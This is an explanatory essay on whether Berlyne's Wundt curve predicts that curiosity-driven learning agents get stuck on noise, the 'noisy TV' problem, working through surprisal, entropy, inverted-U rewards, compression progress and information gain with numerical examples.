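# Does the Wundt curve predict that curious agents will be drawn to noise?

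## The Wundt curve, curiosity rewards and the noisy television

The Wundt curve is an inverted-U relation between how intense, novel, complex or surprising a stimulus is and how much people like it. Liking rises to a peak somewhere in the middle and then falls. Psychologists first drew the curve for simple sensations such as tastes and later applied it to music, pictures and patterns.

The noisy television problem in artificial intelligence affects learning programs that receive a reward whenever they fail to predict something, which encourages them to explore. If such a program encounters a source of pure randomness, such as a screen of static, its predictions keep failing and it keeps receiving the reward. It can then stay in front of the screen indefinitely and explore nothing else.

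The Wundt curve and curiosity rewards both concern how surprise affects an observer, but they measure different things. We therefore can't assume that curious machines are drawn to static for the same reason that people enjoy a surprising tune.

### Wundt's curve and Berlyne's

The curve is named after Wilhelm Wundt, the German psychologist whose textbook *Grundzüge der physiologischen Psychologie* ("Principles of Physiological Psychology") appeared in 1874. Wundt wanted to know how the feeling that accompanies a sensation changes as the sensation grows stronger. One of his examples was sweetness, which gradually becomes unpleasant as it gets stronger. On a graph with intensity along the bottom and pleasantness up the side, the line starts at zero, because a taste too weak to notice produces no feeling. It rises to a maximum, then falls through zero into displeasure. The line can differ between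 sensations. Wundt observed that bitter produces much stronger feelings than sweet at equal intensities. He proposed a general shape for the curve and did not specify the height or position of its peak.

Wundt's curve did not involve surprise. Daniel Berlyne (1924–1976), a psychologist of curiosity and exploration, introduced it when he kept the shape of the curve but replaced intensity on the horizontal axis with "arousal potential", the overall capacity of a stimulus to excite or alert someone. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) lists three kinds of feature that contribute to arousal potential. Psychophysical features are physical properties of the stimulus. *Examining Complexity across Domains* (Marin and Leder, 2013) gives brightness, saturation and intensity as examples, so Wundt's original variable is still one of several that count. Ecological features concern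 meaning and include signals that people respond to from birth or learn to respond to, such as a siren heard by a driver.

The remaining group, the collative variables, matters most here and includes novelty, surprise, complexity, uncertainty and conflict. "Collative" comes from collation, or comparison, because none of these properties belongs to a stimulus alone. A sound is novel compared with what the listener has heard before, and surprising compared with what the listener expected. A pattern's complexity depends on how its parts compare with one another. Berlyne thought that the collative variables had more arousal potential than anything else. Marin and Leder interpret his theory to mean that liking depends on how complex or novel a thing seems to the perceiver, rather than on objective measurements.

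To explain why liking should rise and then fall, Berlyne proposed two systems in the brain that respond to arousal in opposite ways. A reward system begins to respond at fairly low levels and then levels off. An aversion system has a higher threshold, so it contributes nothing at first, but once it starts it eventually outgrows the reward. If *a* stands for arousal potential, the pleasantness of a stimulus is

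H(a) = R(a) − A(a),

where R is the contribution of the reward system and A the size of the aversion. At low *a* only R is at work and the sum climbs. The peak comes at the point where a little more arousal adds exactly as much aversion as reward. Further along, the two cancel and the stimulus leaves the person indifferent, and beyond that point it is unpleasant. Two steadily rising quantities are enough to produce a hump.

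Marin and colleagues point out that later brain research did not support the kind of arousal Berlyne had in mind. The curve could still hold, since any two processes with suitable thresholds would give the same shape. Researchers also dispute whether that shape appears reliably in people's judgments. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* notes that studies of complexity and preference disagree even about the direction of the effect.

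Berlyne called the vertical axis "hedonic value". Marin and colleagues explain that the term covers pleasantness and preference, which researchers measure by asking people, as well as reward value and incentive value, which they measure by watching behaviour. Berlyne allowed that these might not share a single basis in the body. A person can stare at a car crash without enjoying it. The distinction between enjoyment and behaviour matters when the observer is a machine, because a machine's reward is defined entirely by its effect on behaviour, and we need not assume the machine likes anything.

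Berlyne also predicted how repetition changes enjoyment. Suppose a piece of music is so new and complicated that it starts beyond the peak, on the unpleasant side. *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music* (Agres, Herremans and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage from Berlyne's work in which repetition first makes such a stimulus less unpleasant and then makes it pleasant. After a peak of pleasantness, it ends in indifference. On the graph, each hearing moves the piece to the left, up the far slope, over the peak and down the near side. A nursery rhyme would start close to the peak or to the left of it, and repetition would only make it duller.

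Repeated exposure makes a stimulus more predictable only if there is something in it to learn. A difficult quartet becomes more familiar over ten hearings because it is the same quartet each time, and the listener gradually picks up its structure. Each frame of static on a screen is a new random pattern, so watching a thousand frames doesn't help the viewer predict the next. The viewer may get used to static in general, but the next frame remains just as unpredictable. Stating this precisely requires a measure of surprise.

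### Surprisal, entropy and what can be learned

Information theory supplies one. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave it beforehand:

surprisal = −log₂ p.

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Someone who thinks a coin is fair gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, so either outcome carries 1 bit of surprisal. Each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6 and carries about 2.58 bits. An outcome the observer was certain of carries 0 bits.

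Entropy is the average surprisal of a source for an observer who knows its true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits, which is also the surprisal of each outcome, since all outcomes of each source are equally likely. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. Because tails is rare, the average is 0.47 bits, less than half that of the fair coin. The bent coin has the lowest entropy of the three sources, even though its tails is the most surprising single outcome.

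Surprisal depends on the observer's beliefs, which can be wrong. Someone who believes a fair coin is the bent one gets 0.15 bits of surprisal from each head and 3.32 bits from each tail. Half the tosses come up heads and half tails, so the average is 1.74 bits per toss. After enough tosses the person revises the belief and the average falls to 1 bit, but further study of the coin will not bring it lower.

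The 0.74 bits that disappeared were reducible uncertainty, which machine learning researchers usually call "epistemic". The 1 bit that stayed is irreducible, or "aleatoric". In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) define epistemic uncertainty through the errors that more experience and learning could remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from processes that are unpredictable in themselves. When the mistaken observer above sees tails, the 3.32 bits combine ignorance of the coin with the coin's own randomness, and the observer can't tell from that single toss how much comes from each.

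Almost all the surprisal in static is irreducible. On a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white at random, every frame carries 10,000 bits of surprisal, even for a viewer who has watched for a year. An ordinary film on the same screen carries far less, because most frames closely resemble the one before.

The border between the two kinds also depends on the learner. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) gives the digits of pi as an example. A very short program computes every digit exactly, but a learner that only counts how often digits follow one another will do no better than guessing, however long it runs, so for that learner pi is equivalent to noise. A machine can therefore get stuck on something lawful if its predictor can't represent the law.

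Psychologists of art took up this vocabulary early. According to Agres and colleagues, Abraham Moles used information-theoretic measures to place works along the Wundt curve, with boredom at the low end and unpleasant effort at the high end. Their own study scored chord sequences by average information content, or average surprisal, using a statistical model trained on 100 trance anthems. The choice of model matters because the same chords would score differently under a model trained on Bach.

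### Rewards for being wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible over time. The reward normally comes from the task, such as points in a game or reaching the exit of a maze. In many tasks such rewards are rare. An agent that must open four doors before it scores anything may wander at random for a very long time before it does, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

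One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience and which has nothing to do with success at the task. The simplest version pays for prediction error. Alongside the part that chooses actions, the agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next. After each step the program compares the prediction with the observation and pays out the gap, usually as a squared distance:

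intrinsic reward = ‖observed next state − predicted next state‖².

In the scheme that Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe, the agent then multiplies this amount by a weight and adds it to the task's reward. The reasoning is that a model predicts badly in places the agent has rarely visited, so rewarding bad predictions sends the agent to new places. If the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, surprisal is the squared error rescaled, plus a constant.

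Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and it can walk down an unfamiliar corridor, toss a fair coin or roll a fair die. The corridor gives a high reward at first because the model can't predict what is there. After a few visits the model has learned the corridor, and the reward drops to zero. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which misses every toss by 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.25 each time, indefinitely. For the die, the best prediction is 3.5 and the average reward is about 2.92. An agent that understands all three options perfectly will therefore keep rolling the die forever. The exact rewards depend on how the designer encodes the outcomes as numbers, but a reward in bits of surprisal would give the same ranking, with 2.58 for the die, 1 for the coin and 0 for the learned corridor.

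The fault in rewarding prediction error is that it rewards irreducible uncertainty as well as reducible uncertainty. Rewarding reducible uncertainty is sensible because it marks a place where the agent has something to learn, and the reward ends once the agent has learned it.

### Where the television came from

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built an early agent of this type in 1990 and soon afterwards identified its weakness. The agent had one neural network, the model, that predicted coming inputs, and another, the controller, that chose actions and received reward in proportion to the model's errors. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes how the two should interact. The controller seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns to predict them, the reward falls, and the controller becomes "bored", in Schmidhuber's term,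 and turns to parts of the world that are still unpredictable.

The rule works only if the model improves. In an environment with real randomness, Schmidhuber argued, the controller will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", because there the errors, and hence the rewards, never stop. His remedy was to reward improvements in the model's predictions instead of their errors, an idea now usually called learning progress. He reached this diagnosis in the 1991 paper by argument. The paper's experiment compared the new agent with one that explored at random, and did not test the older error-seeking agent in a noisy environment. Still, the argument assumes only that the reward persists and that the agent is competent enough to collect it. In 2010, Schmidhuber wrote that the original design had "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that the model would improve wherever its errors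 were high. He added that a predictor with too little computing power would cause the same problem as noise.

The noisy screen appears in Schmidhuber's 2010 survey, not in the 1991 paper. The survey compares an agent that sits permanently in the dark, where its visual input soon becomes perfectly predictable, with one that sits in front of a screen of white noise, which is full of surprise in the information-theoretic sense. Schmidhuber calls both inputs boring because neither contains a pattern left to discover, and concludes that surprisal is the wrong definition of surprise for a curious agent. The survey also imagines a world of red boxes, each holding a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, each holding white noise. An agent rewarded for learning opens the red boxes, while an agent rewarded for prediction error would earn more reward by continuing to look into the blue ones.

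The current name became common after curiosity rewards were revived in the late 2010s, a history that Mavor-Parker and colleagues recount. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues brought back prediction-error rewards with a safeguard that had the agent predict only those features of the scene its own actions could affect. The agent should then ignore noise it can't influence, such as static that flickers by itself or leaves moving in the wind. Yuri Burda and colleagues then gave an agent a remote control. Pressing a button unpredictably changed what was on the screen, so the noise depended on the agent's actions and the safeguard no longer excluded it. Researchers have since called the general difficulty the "noisy TV problem", and some speak of "stochastic traps".

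The television stands for any source whose outcomes remain unpredictable however much data the agent gathers, and which the agent can keep returning to. Noise that the agent triggers itself is harder for designers to deal with. Even a capable, well-trained agent can fall into the trap. The die-roller in the previous section had learned everything there was to learn and was maximising its reward correctly.

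### What the curve could be a theory of

The Wundt curve and curiosity rewards lead to opposite responses to static. Fresh random frames have as much surprisal as a screen can deliver. They also score high on a common objective measure of complexity described by Marin and Leder, the size of a compressed image file. Repetitive images shrink when compressed, but random pixels hardly shrink at all. Taken literally, Berlyne's curve therefore puts strong noise far out on the right, where aversion outweighs reward, and predicts that an observer will dislike it and turn away, whereas the curious agent keeps watching the noisy television.

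That contrast is suggestive, but it mixes three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the curve describes people at all, which experiments can test by studying what people say they like and what they choose to look at. Static is a difficult case because Berlyne's theory concerns complexity as people experience it, and a viewer may well see a screen of static as simple, uniform grey fuzz.

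When engineers reward agents for plain prediction error, the reward does not follow the Wundt curve. It keeps rising as the error rises, with no peak and no aversion. These agents' attraction to noise is what one would expect of R without A, so it is no evidence for or against Berlyne's theory.

Designers could build the Wundt curve into an agent's reward, so that moderate surprise earns the largest reward and extremes earn less or are penalized. This should keep the agent from getting stuck on a screen of full static, provided that the curve peaks well below the screen's surprisal. It may not work for fainter noise, because learning can't remove that noise either. A biased coin, for example, has an average surprisal that learning can't reduce below a fixed level. If that level is near the peak, the agent could keep watching the coin.

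## What the mathematics says about rising and inverted-U rewards

### What a perfect model still earns

Suppose an agent's reward for each observation is its surprisal in bits. Write p(x) for the true probability of an outcome x, and q(x) for the probability that the agent's model gave it. The agent receives −log₂ q(x) whenever x occurs, and x occurs with probability p(x), so the average reward per step is

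−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the source. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal per step from believing q when the truth is p. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The observer who mistook a fair coin for a bent one averaged 1.74 bits of surprisal per toss, with 1 bit from entropy and 0.74 bits from divergence.

Learning reduces the divergence but not the entropy, so as the model improves, the average reward falls to H(p) and stays there. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain what this means for agents that predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. If the transitions between observations are random, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition even with a perfect model, so the agent will seek the transitions with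 the highest entropy.

The entropy enters the reward through an approximation, which Achiam and Sastry (2017) describe in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to reward the agent for D, the gap between its model and the world, but the agent can't compute D without knowing the true probabilities. Since D equals the average surprisal minus the entropy, they dropped the entropy and rewarded surprisal alone. They considered this reasonable as long as the entropy is small and the model is still far from the truth. The approximation therefore works best when the agent has most to learn, and fails at the end of learning, when D has fallen to zero and the average reward is just the entropy.

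Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, find the same fault in rewards based on distance. They call the irreducible part of the model's error the "noise floor". Rewarding raw error amounts to setting that floor at zero everywhere, which is correct only in a fully deterministic world. For the coin coded as 0 and 1, the floor is 0.5.

### A thousand steps of coin and pattern

Give the agent 1,000 steps and two screens. One shows the tosses of a fair coin, and the other repeats a binary pattern that the model needs 50 steps to learn. Each toss carries 1 bit, so the coin pays 1,000 bits over the whole run. The pattern pays 1 bit per symbol while the model can only guess, and nothing once the model knows what comes next. That makes about 50 bits at most, and less if the model learns gradually. (A model that made confident wrong guesses could collect more, but only until it corrected them.)

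An agent gains nothing by spending part of its time on the pattern. If it spends 50 steps on the pattern and 950 on the coin, it earns at most 1,000 bits, the same as it would have earned from the coin alone.

A pattern with more possible symbols does better for a while. With eight, each symbol carries 3 bits while the model predicts no better than chance, and 50 steps of learning can yield up to 150 bits of reward. The agent's best plan is then to learn the pattern first and move to the coin afterwards, for a total of up to 1,100 bits. Achiam and Sastry relied on something like this when they argued that noise-seeking may not matter in practice. They reasoned that an intrinsic reward is most useful long before the model is complete, and that if the agent finds the task's own reward in that time, noise-seeking should never appear.

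Their argument works only if the learnable parts of the world are at first more surprising than the noise. A fair 16-sided die carries 4 bits per roll, so it would be more surprising than the eight-symbol pattern from the first step. Their robot-control tasks, where the surprisal reward did well, had deterministic dynamics and therefore no such noise, although the Atari games they also used had some randomness. Burda and colleagues did not see agents drawn to noise in their games either, and saw it only after they put a television in a maze.

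Most agents discount future rewards, which shrinks the coin's initial advantage over the binary pattern but doesn't remove it. Under the usual scheme, a reward k steps away is multiplied by βᵏ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, explains that the choice of discount makes an agent far-sighted or near-sighted. With β at 0.99, endless coin flips are worth 100 bits and the pattern at most 39.5. With β at 0.9, the figures are 10 and 9.95, so a near-sighted agent is almost indifferent at the start. Once the model has learned the pattern, the next coin flip gives a reward of 1 bit and the next step of the pattern gives 0, so the agent prefers the coin under any discount.

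Giving the agent a better way of learning doesn't help either. The agents in *AIXIjs* are Bayesian. Each one assigns weights to many hypotheses about how its world works and predicts using the weighted average of their predictions. After every observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an "entropy-seeking" agent of this type, which values an action by the surprisal it expects under its own averaged prediction. In deterministic worlds, such an agent does as well in the long run as any agent could, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), but in worlds with randomness, the noise distracts it from working out which world it is in.

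Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands on one side nine times in ten, but doesn't know which side. Its averaged prediction is fifty-fifty, so it expects 1 bit of surprisal from the next toss. Of this, 0.47 bits is the coin's own entropy, which would remain even if the agent knew which side the coin favours. The other 0.53 bits is the information the toss is expected to give about which side that is. In a deterministic world, every hypothesis predicts with certainty, so the coin's share would be zero and seeking surprisal would be the same as seeking knowledge. In a random world the two differ, because noise also produces surprisal. In the *AIXIjs* demonstration, entropy-seeking agents in a grid with one randomly flashing tile fixate on that tile and stop exploring. An agent rewarded for information gain, as proposed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau,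 Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), ignores it.

### Bending the reward into a curve

One possible repair is to pay less for extreme surprise. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give a formula for a robot that prefers an intermediate level of novelty:

reward = C₁ · exp(−C₂ · (E − E*)²).

In the inverted-U reward, E is the robot's latest prediction error, E* is the error level the designer wants it to prefer, and C₁ and C₂ set the height and narrowness of the peak. The paper lists this reward directly after the simple rising reward, C · E.

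Rob Saunders and John Gero had already used a curve closer to Berlyne's in a program that evaluated design patterns. According to Wu's *Computational Curiosity* (2015), the program computed S-shaped curves for reward and punishment, both rising with novelty, and subtracted punishment from reward. This put Berlyne's R minus A into specific formulas. The difference can fall below zero, unlike the bell curve of Oudeyer and Kaplan. Sun, Qian and Miao draw a similar curve in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) and add that the best level may differ between individuals.

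A simpler curve makes the arithmetic easy. Let the reward for an observation with surprisal s, in bits, be

h(s) = s(8 − s)/16.

The function h is zero at 0 bits, rises to its maximum of 1 at 4 bits, returns to zero at 8 bits and is negative beyond that. The table gives the total reward from 1,000 steps at each of four sources, for an agent whose reward is surprisal and for one whose reward is h. The two rewards have different units, so totals can be compared only within a column.

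| Source | Surprisal per step after learning | Total if reward is surprisal | Total if reward is h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary pattern, learned in 50 steps | 0 bits | up to 50 | up to 22 |
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 1,000 | 438 |
| Fair 16-sided die | 4 bits | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Uniform noise over 256 symbols | 8 bits | 8,000 | 0 |

Under the Wundt curve, the noise over 256 symbols drops from the best source to the worst, and a full screen of static, at 10,000 bits per frame, would earn a huge negative reward. The curve therefore steers the agent away from the strongest noise, as a designer would hope. But the agent can still get stuck on moderate noise. The 16-sided die now earns the maximum reward on every roll, indefinitely, because no amount of learning can bring its surprisal below 4 bits.

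Wu sorts models of curiosity by whether the agent avoids only boredom or also avoids "anxiety", meaning too much stimulation. A rising reward makes the agent avoid only boredom, while an inverted-U reward makes it avoid both. Noise at the peak of the inverted U is neither boring nor too stimulating, so neither reward steers the agent away from it.

In one respect, the trap under h is harder to leave than the trap under a rising reward. Under a rising reward, something learnable can give more reward than the noise for a time, as the eight-symbol pattern did. Under h, the die gives the maximum reward of 1 every time, so nothing can exceed it even briefly. For example, a learnable pattern over 256 symbols might have surprisal that falls evenly from 8 bits to 0 in 50 steps. Under h, its reward rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, for a total of about 33, while 50 steps at the die give 50. An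 agent whose reward is surprisal would get about 150 bits from the first 25 steps of that pattern, against 100 from the die, so it would half-learn the pattern before leaving.

Harder material gets an even lower reward. If a lawful sequence uses 4,096 different symbols and the model still treats them as equally likely, each symbol carries 12 bits of surprisal and h gives a reward of −3. After enough study the surprisal would fall and the reward would turn positive, but a short-sighted agent would leave before then. A difficult subject and pure noise have the same surprisal at first, and h depends only on surprisal, so it rewards them equally.

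These results hold for any curve with a peak, whatever its formula. Noise whose level of surprise matches the peak earns the highest reward, and moving the peak only changes which noise that is. If the designer moves the peak to zero, noise no longer traps the agent, but the agent then prefers a blank wall to everything else, like the agent Schmidhuber imagined sitting permanently in the dark.

Oudeyer and Kaplan criticized their formula for a different reason. They wrote that an engineer has to choose E* by intuition, and that a single value may suit some parts of the robot's experience and not others. But even a perfect choice of E* would leave the robot exposed to noise of that strength.

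### Turning the noise down

Even if the noise in an agent's world lies well away from the peak, the agent may be able to reach the peak by controlling how much of the noise it receives. Each pixel in a screen of random black and white carries 1 bit, and since the pixels are independent, their surprisals add up. An agent facing all 10,000 pixels does badly, but if it turns its camera until only four are in view, each frame carries exactly 4 bits and earns the maximum reward.

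The agent does not need to work this out in advance. It earns 0 with eight pixels in view, 0.44 with seven, 0.75 with six, 0.94 with five and 1 with four, so ordinary trial and error will lead it to the peak through a series of small turns. The same curve that deters the agent from watching the whole screen therefore draws it to a corner of the screen. If the noise is too weak, the agent can watch more sources at once, such as four coins instead of one.

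An agent can't always make this adjustment. With a single coin and no way to add another, it gets a reward of 0.44 per toss, which is below the maximum but above the 0 it gets from anything it has already learned. A curve like h keeps an agent away from noise permanently only if every source of noise within reach stays at 8 bits or more however the agent observes it.

### Rewarding each outcome or rewarding the average

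In the table, every outcome of a given random source has the same surprisal. Most real sources are uneven, so the designer has to decide whether to apply the curve to single outcomes or to the source as a whole. For example, a screen might be blank half the time and otherwise show one of 64 equally likely pictures. A blank has a probability of 1/2 and carries 1 bit, while each picture has a probability of 1/128 and carries 7 bits. The average is 4 bits, the same as for the 16-sided die.

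If the agent applies the curve to each outcome as it arrives, a blank gives a reward of h(1) = 0.44 and a picture gives h(7) = 0.44, so the screen yields 0.44 per step. If the agent first averages the surprisal and then applies the curve, the reward is h(4) = 1, the highest any source can give, even though no single outcome is moderately surprising.

For this curve the difference has an exact form:

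average of h(s) = h(average of s) − variance of s / 16.

Surprisals of 1 and 7 are each 3 bits from their mean, so the variance is 9 and the difference is 9/16, or 0.56. The die's surprisal has no variance, and its reward is 1 by either method. The problem doesn't arise when the reward is surprisal itself, because the average reward is then the average surprisal.

Both methods have a basis in Berlyne's theory. Wu reports that Berlyne measured uncertainty by listing the possible events, assigning them probabilities and computing the entropy, which describes a whole situation. Surprisingness, by contrast, arises when a particular event contradicts an expectation. In later work, Oudeyer and Kaplan apply their bell curve to each prediction error separately, whereas the study of trance music scored each chord sequence by its average. A listener's rating of a whole piece and a machine's reward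 at each step could therefore differ for the same sounds, even if both followed the same curve.

Which noise is likely to attract an agent depends on whether the curve applies to each outcome or to an average. If it applies to each outcome, the most rewarding source is one whose outcomes all carry about 4 bits. If it applies to averages, any source that averages 4 bits is equally rewarding, however uneven its outcomes. If the average covers all recent experience regardless of source, an agent could also divide its time equally between a blank wall at 0 bits and the 256-symbol noise at 8, average 4 bits, and receive a reward of 1 per step, even though neither gives any reward on its own.

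### What the calculation assumes

The totals above assume that surprise does not fade. The thousandth roll of the die counts as much as the first, because its surprisal is the same. Some programs that use a Wundt curve work differently. Saunders and Gero applied theirs to novelty, measured by how little a pattern resembled those the program had already processed, so all sixteen faces of a die would soon be familiar. Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher, who adapted the design for game characters, added a stage that reduces the response to repeated events before the curve is applied, as Wu describes.

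Fading would eventually stop noise from holding the agent's attention, but it can make strong noise more attractive in the meantime. If the effective surprise of any source halves with every 100 steps of exposure, the die's total reward over 1,000 steps is about 217 instead of 1,000. The total for the 256-symbol noise is about 288 instead of 0, because its effective surprise starts at the far end of the curve and passes the peak as it falls. Berlyne predicted the same rise and fall for a difficult piece of music heard many times.

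The model must also be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true frequencies. Otherwise the divergence between them adds to the entropy, and the agent can be rewarded for surprise that isn't in the source. Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a class of models, or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem as true randomness. For Schmidhuber's digit-counting learner, each digit of pi carries about 3.32 bits and always earns 0.97 under h, which is almost the maximum.

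Bhaskara and Wang deal with limited models by defining the noise floor as the error that a particular model and training method will end up with. By that definition, the digits of pi count as noise for the digit-counter. Bhaskara and Wang's reward would therefore fall towards zero on them, provided the agent can estimate the floor accurately.

The calculation also assumes that the agent records exact outcomes, and recording less detail can change the reward. If the agent records only whether the 16-sided die came up odd or even, the die carries 1 bit and the reward is 0.44. If it sorts the 256 symbols into 16 equal groups and records only the group, the noise carries 4 bits and the reward rises from zero to the maximum. Burda and colleagues compared agents that predicted raw pixels with agents that predicted various compressed descriptions of the scene. In principle, some of these descriptions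 should leave out certain kinds of noise, while others may keep it.

Another difficulty is that the surprisal of a continuous measurement depends on its unit. If surprisal is computed from the probability density, recording a position in centimetres instead of metres adds 6.64 bits to every observation. This changes little under a rising reward, since every option's surprisal increases by the same amount, but under an inverted-U reward it can move a source from one side of the peak to the other.

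People seldom register exact outcomes. A viewer who sees only grey fuzz gets close to 0 bits from each frame of static, which puts the screen at the boring end of the curve.

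## Three explanations of why people tire of static

In Berlyne's theory, static is too surprising to enjoy. A viewer who sees it as grey fuzz, however, has little reason to keep watching because it is hardly surprising at all. Schmidhuber gave a third explanation, that people enjoy learning and static has nothing in it to learn.

All three explanations predict that people won't watch a screen of static for long. Their predictions differ about weaker noise, about how the feeling changes with time, and about random sequences that people can follow in detail. They therefore differ about whether people could get stuck on the kinds of noise that trap machines.

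### Strong surprise as something unpleasant

Strictly speaking, Berlyne's theory explains why people dislike static, not why it bores them. On this theory, a blank screen causes no arousal and leaves the viewer indifferent, while static is unpleasant. Someone who had to look at one or the other should therefore choose the blank screen.

In this theory, only the amount of arousal matters, not its source. Suppose one screen shows random frames, another shows frames generated by a hidden rule, and a new viewer can predict neither. The viewer should find both screens equally unpleasant at first. Weak noise, such as a single lamp flickering at random, should be mildly pleasant for as long as it stays arousing.

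Viewers might even come to like static more with time, as Berlyne expected of difficult music, moving from displeasure to enjoyment and then to indifference. Static offers nothing to learn, so the change would have to come from habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening.

### Learning as the source of interest

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an observer that stores everything it has seen and keeps looking for ways to store it in fewer bits. Any regularity allows a shorter description. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortens the record of a great many falling apples. The observer's reward is the number of bits that its latest improvement saves, which Schmidhuber calls compression progress. If B is how compressible some data seem to the observer, their interest is the rate at which B changes:

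interest = ∂B/∂t.

Compression and prediction are closely related because an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits, the outcome's surprisal, to record an outcome of probability p. The length of the stored record is therefore roughly the total surprisal under the observer's model plus the bits needed to describe the model.

Suppose a record of 1,000 binary symbols repeats a block of 50. An observer who hasn't noticed the repetition needs 1,000 bits to store the record. After noticing it, the observer can store the block and a short instruction to repeat it, which might take 70 bits, so the discovery brings a reward of about 930. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits however long the observer studies it, so there is no reward.

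The comparison has to use the same data before and after, as Schmidhuber stresses in the 2010 survey. Otherwise an observer could appear to improve just by turning from static to a blank wall, where prediction is easier.

Schmidhuber rejects surprisal as a measure of interest because neither static nor darkness offers progress. But the observer can't be certain that a source is random. In the 2008 paper, it loses interest in data that seem, from experience so far, likely to stay incompressible, or that would take too much effort to compress. Boredom with noise is then a fallible judgement that further study isn't worthwhile.

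In this theory, interest comes from progress, so the level of complexity at which interest peaks depends on what the observer already knows and can learn next. Schmidhuber contrasts this with earlier work in aesthetics, including Max Bense's, that looked for an ideal ratio of order to complexity. His argument draws on examples from art, music and science, and doesn't by itself show that people respond to progress rather than to some middle level of surprise.

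Schaul, Pape and colleagues, in *Coherence Progress* (2011), drew a Wundt curve to express the same idea, with novelty on the horizontal axis and interest on the vertical axis. Because "noise is always novel", as they wrote, it stays at the right-hand end, where interest is low. In Berlyne's version the curve falls because strong arousal is unpleasant, but here it falls because the observer can't learn the material. A mathematics textbook is also at the right-hand end for most children, but unlike noise, it can move left as they learn.

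Schaul and colleagues wanted a measure of interest that didn't depend on how a particular observer learns. They used a fixed compression program to measure how much a new observation adds to the links among the observations so far. Two items are linked if compressing them together takes fewer bits than compressing them separately. A random item shares nothing with the others, so it scores about zero. Schaul and colleagues also considered a simpler measure, the number of extra bits needed to store each new item, but rejected it because random items would always score highest, as they would with a reward for surprisal.

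If the same incompressible item of n bits keeps appearing, its first repeat scores n/2, the next n/4, and so on. A frozen frame of static would therefore be briefly interesting by this measure, because the observer can learn that it recurs, but a stream of fresh frames would not.

To test the measure, Schaul and colleagues had a program build a collection of Wikipedia articles on animals, always adding the one with the highest score. Starting from the article on humans, it added chimpanzee, hippopotamus, jaguar and leopard. It could also pick an empty article or a randomly scrambled one, but it never did, which confirms that the measure gives low scores to both emptiness and noise. The experiment had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people's interest follows the same scores.

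### A coin of unknown bias

Information gain is another way to measure learning, and in simple cases we can calculate it exactly. Suppose an observer has a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ, and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected information gain about θ from the next toss is the entropy of the observer's prediction for that toss, minus the average entropy the prediction would have if the observer knew θ.

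After n tosses, the variance of the observer's beliefs about θ is about θ(1 − θ)/n. The entropy of a coin, plotted against θ, is a curve that bends downwards with a curvature of 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The gap between the entropy at the average and the average entropy is about half the variance times the curvature:

expected information gain ≈ ½ × θ(1 − θ)/n × 1/(θ(1 − θ)) = 1/(2n).

The bias cancels out, so the approximation is the same for every coin that can land either way. It is in nats, the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the gain is about 0.72/n bits.

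The table gives exact values for a coin whose tosses so far have split evenly between heads and tails.

| Tosses seen | Surprisal of the next toss | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the observer's surprisal totals about 1,004 bits on average, of which only about 4 come from not knowing the coin's bias. An agent rewarded for surprisal gets all 1,004 bits as reward, while an agent rewarded for information gain soon gets more reward almost anywhere else that it can learn something.

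The result doesn't depend on this particular measure. EPFL's *Artificial Neural Networks (Gerstner). Solutions for week 13*, a set of worked exercises from the Swiss university, defines information gain as the total change in the agent's estimated probabilities. Apart from a small correction, it equals

2 × prediction error / (n + 1),

where the prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to what happened. For a fair coin the error stays near ½ forever, but the growing denominator drives the gain to zero. Each new toss is as unexpected as ever, but it has less and less influence on an estimate that already rests on many others.

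The gain from each toss of the coin never quite reaches zero. If θ can take any value, each doubling of the number of tosses adds about half a bit to the total gain. If θ can take only a few values, the total is limited. For example, if the coin is known to favour one side nine times in ten, the only thing left to learn is which side, which is 1 bit of information. The first toss is expected to supply 0.53 bits and the second 0.21, and the expected total can't exceed 1 bit however many tosses follow.

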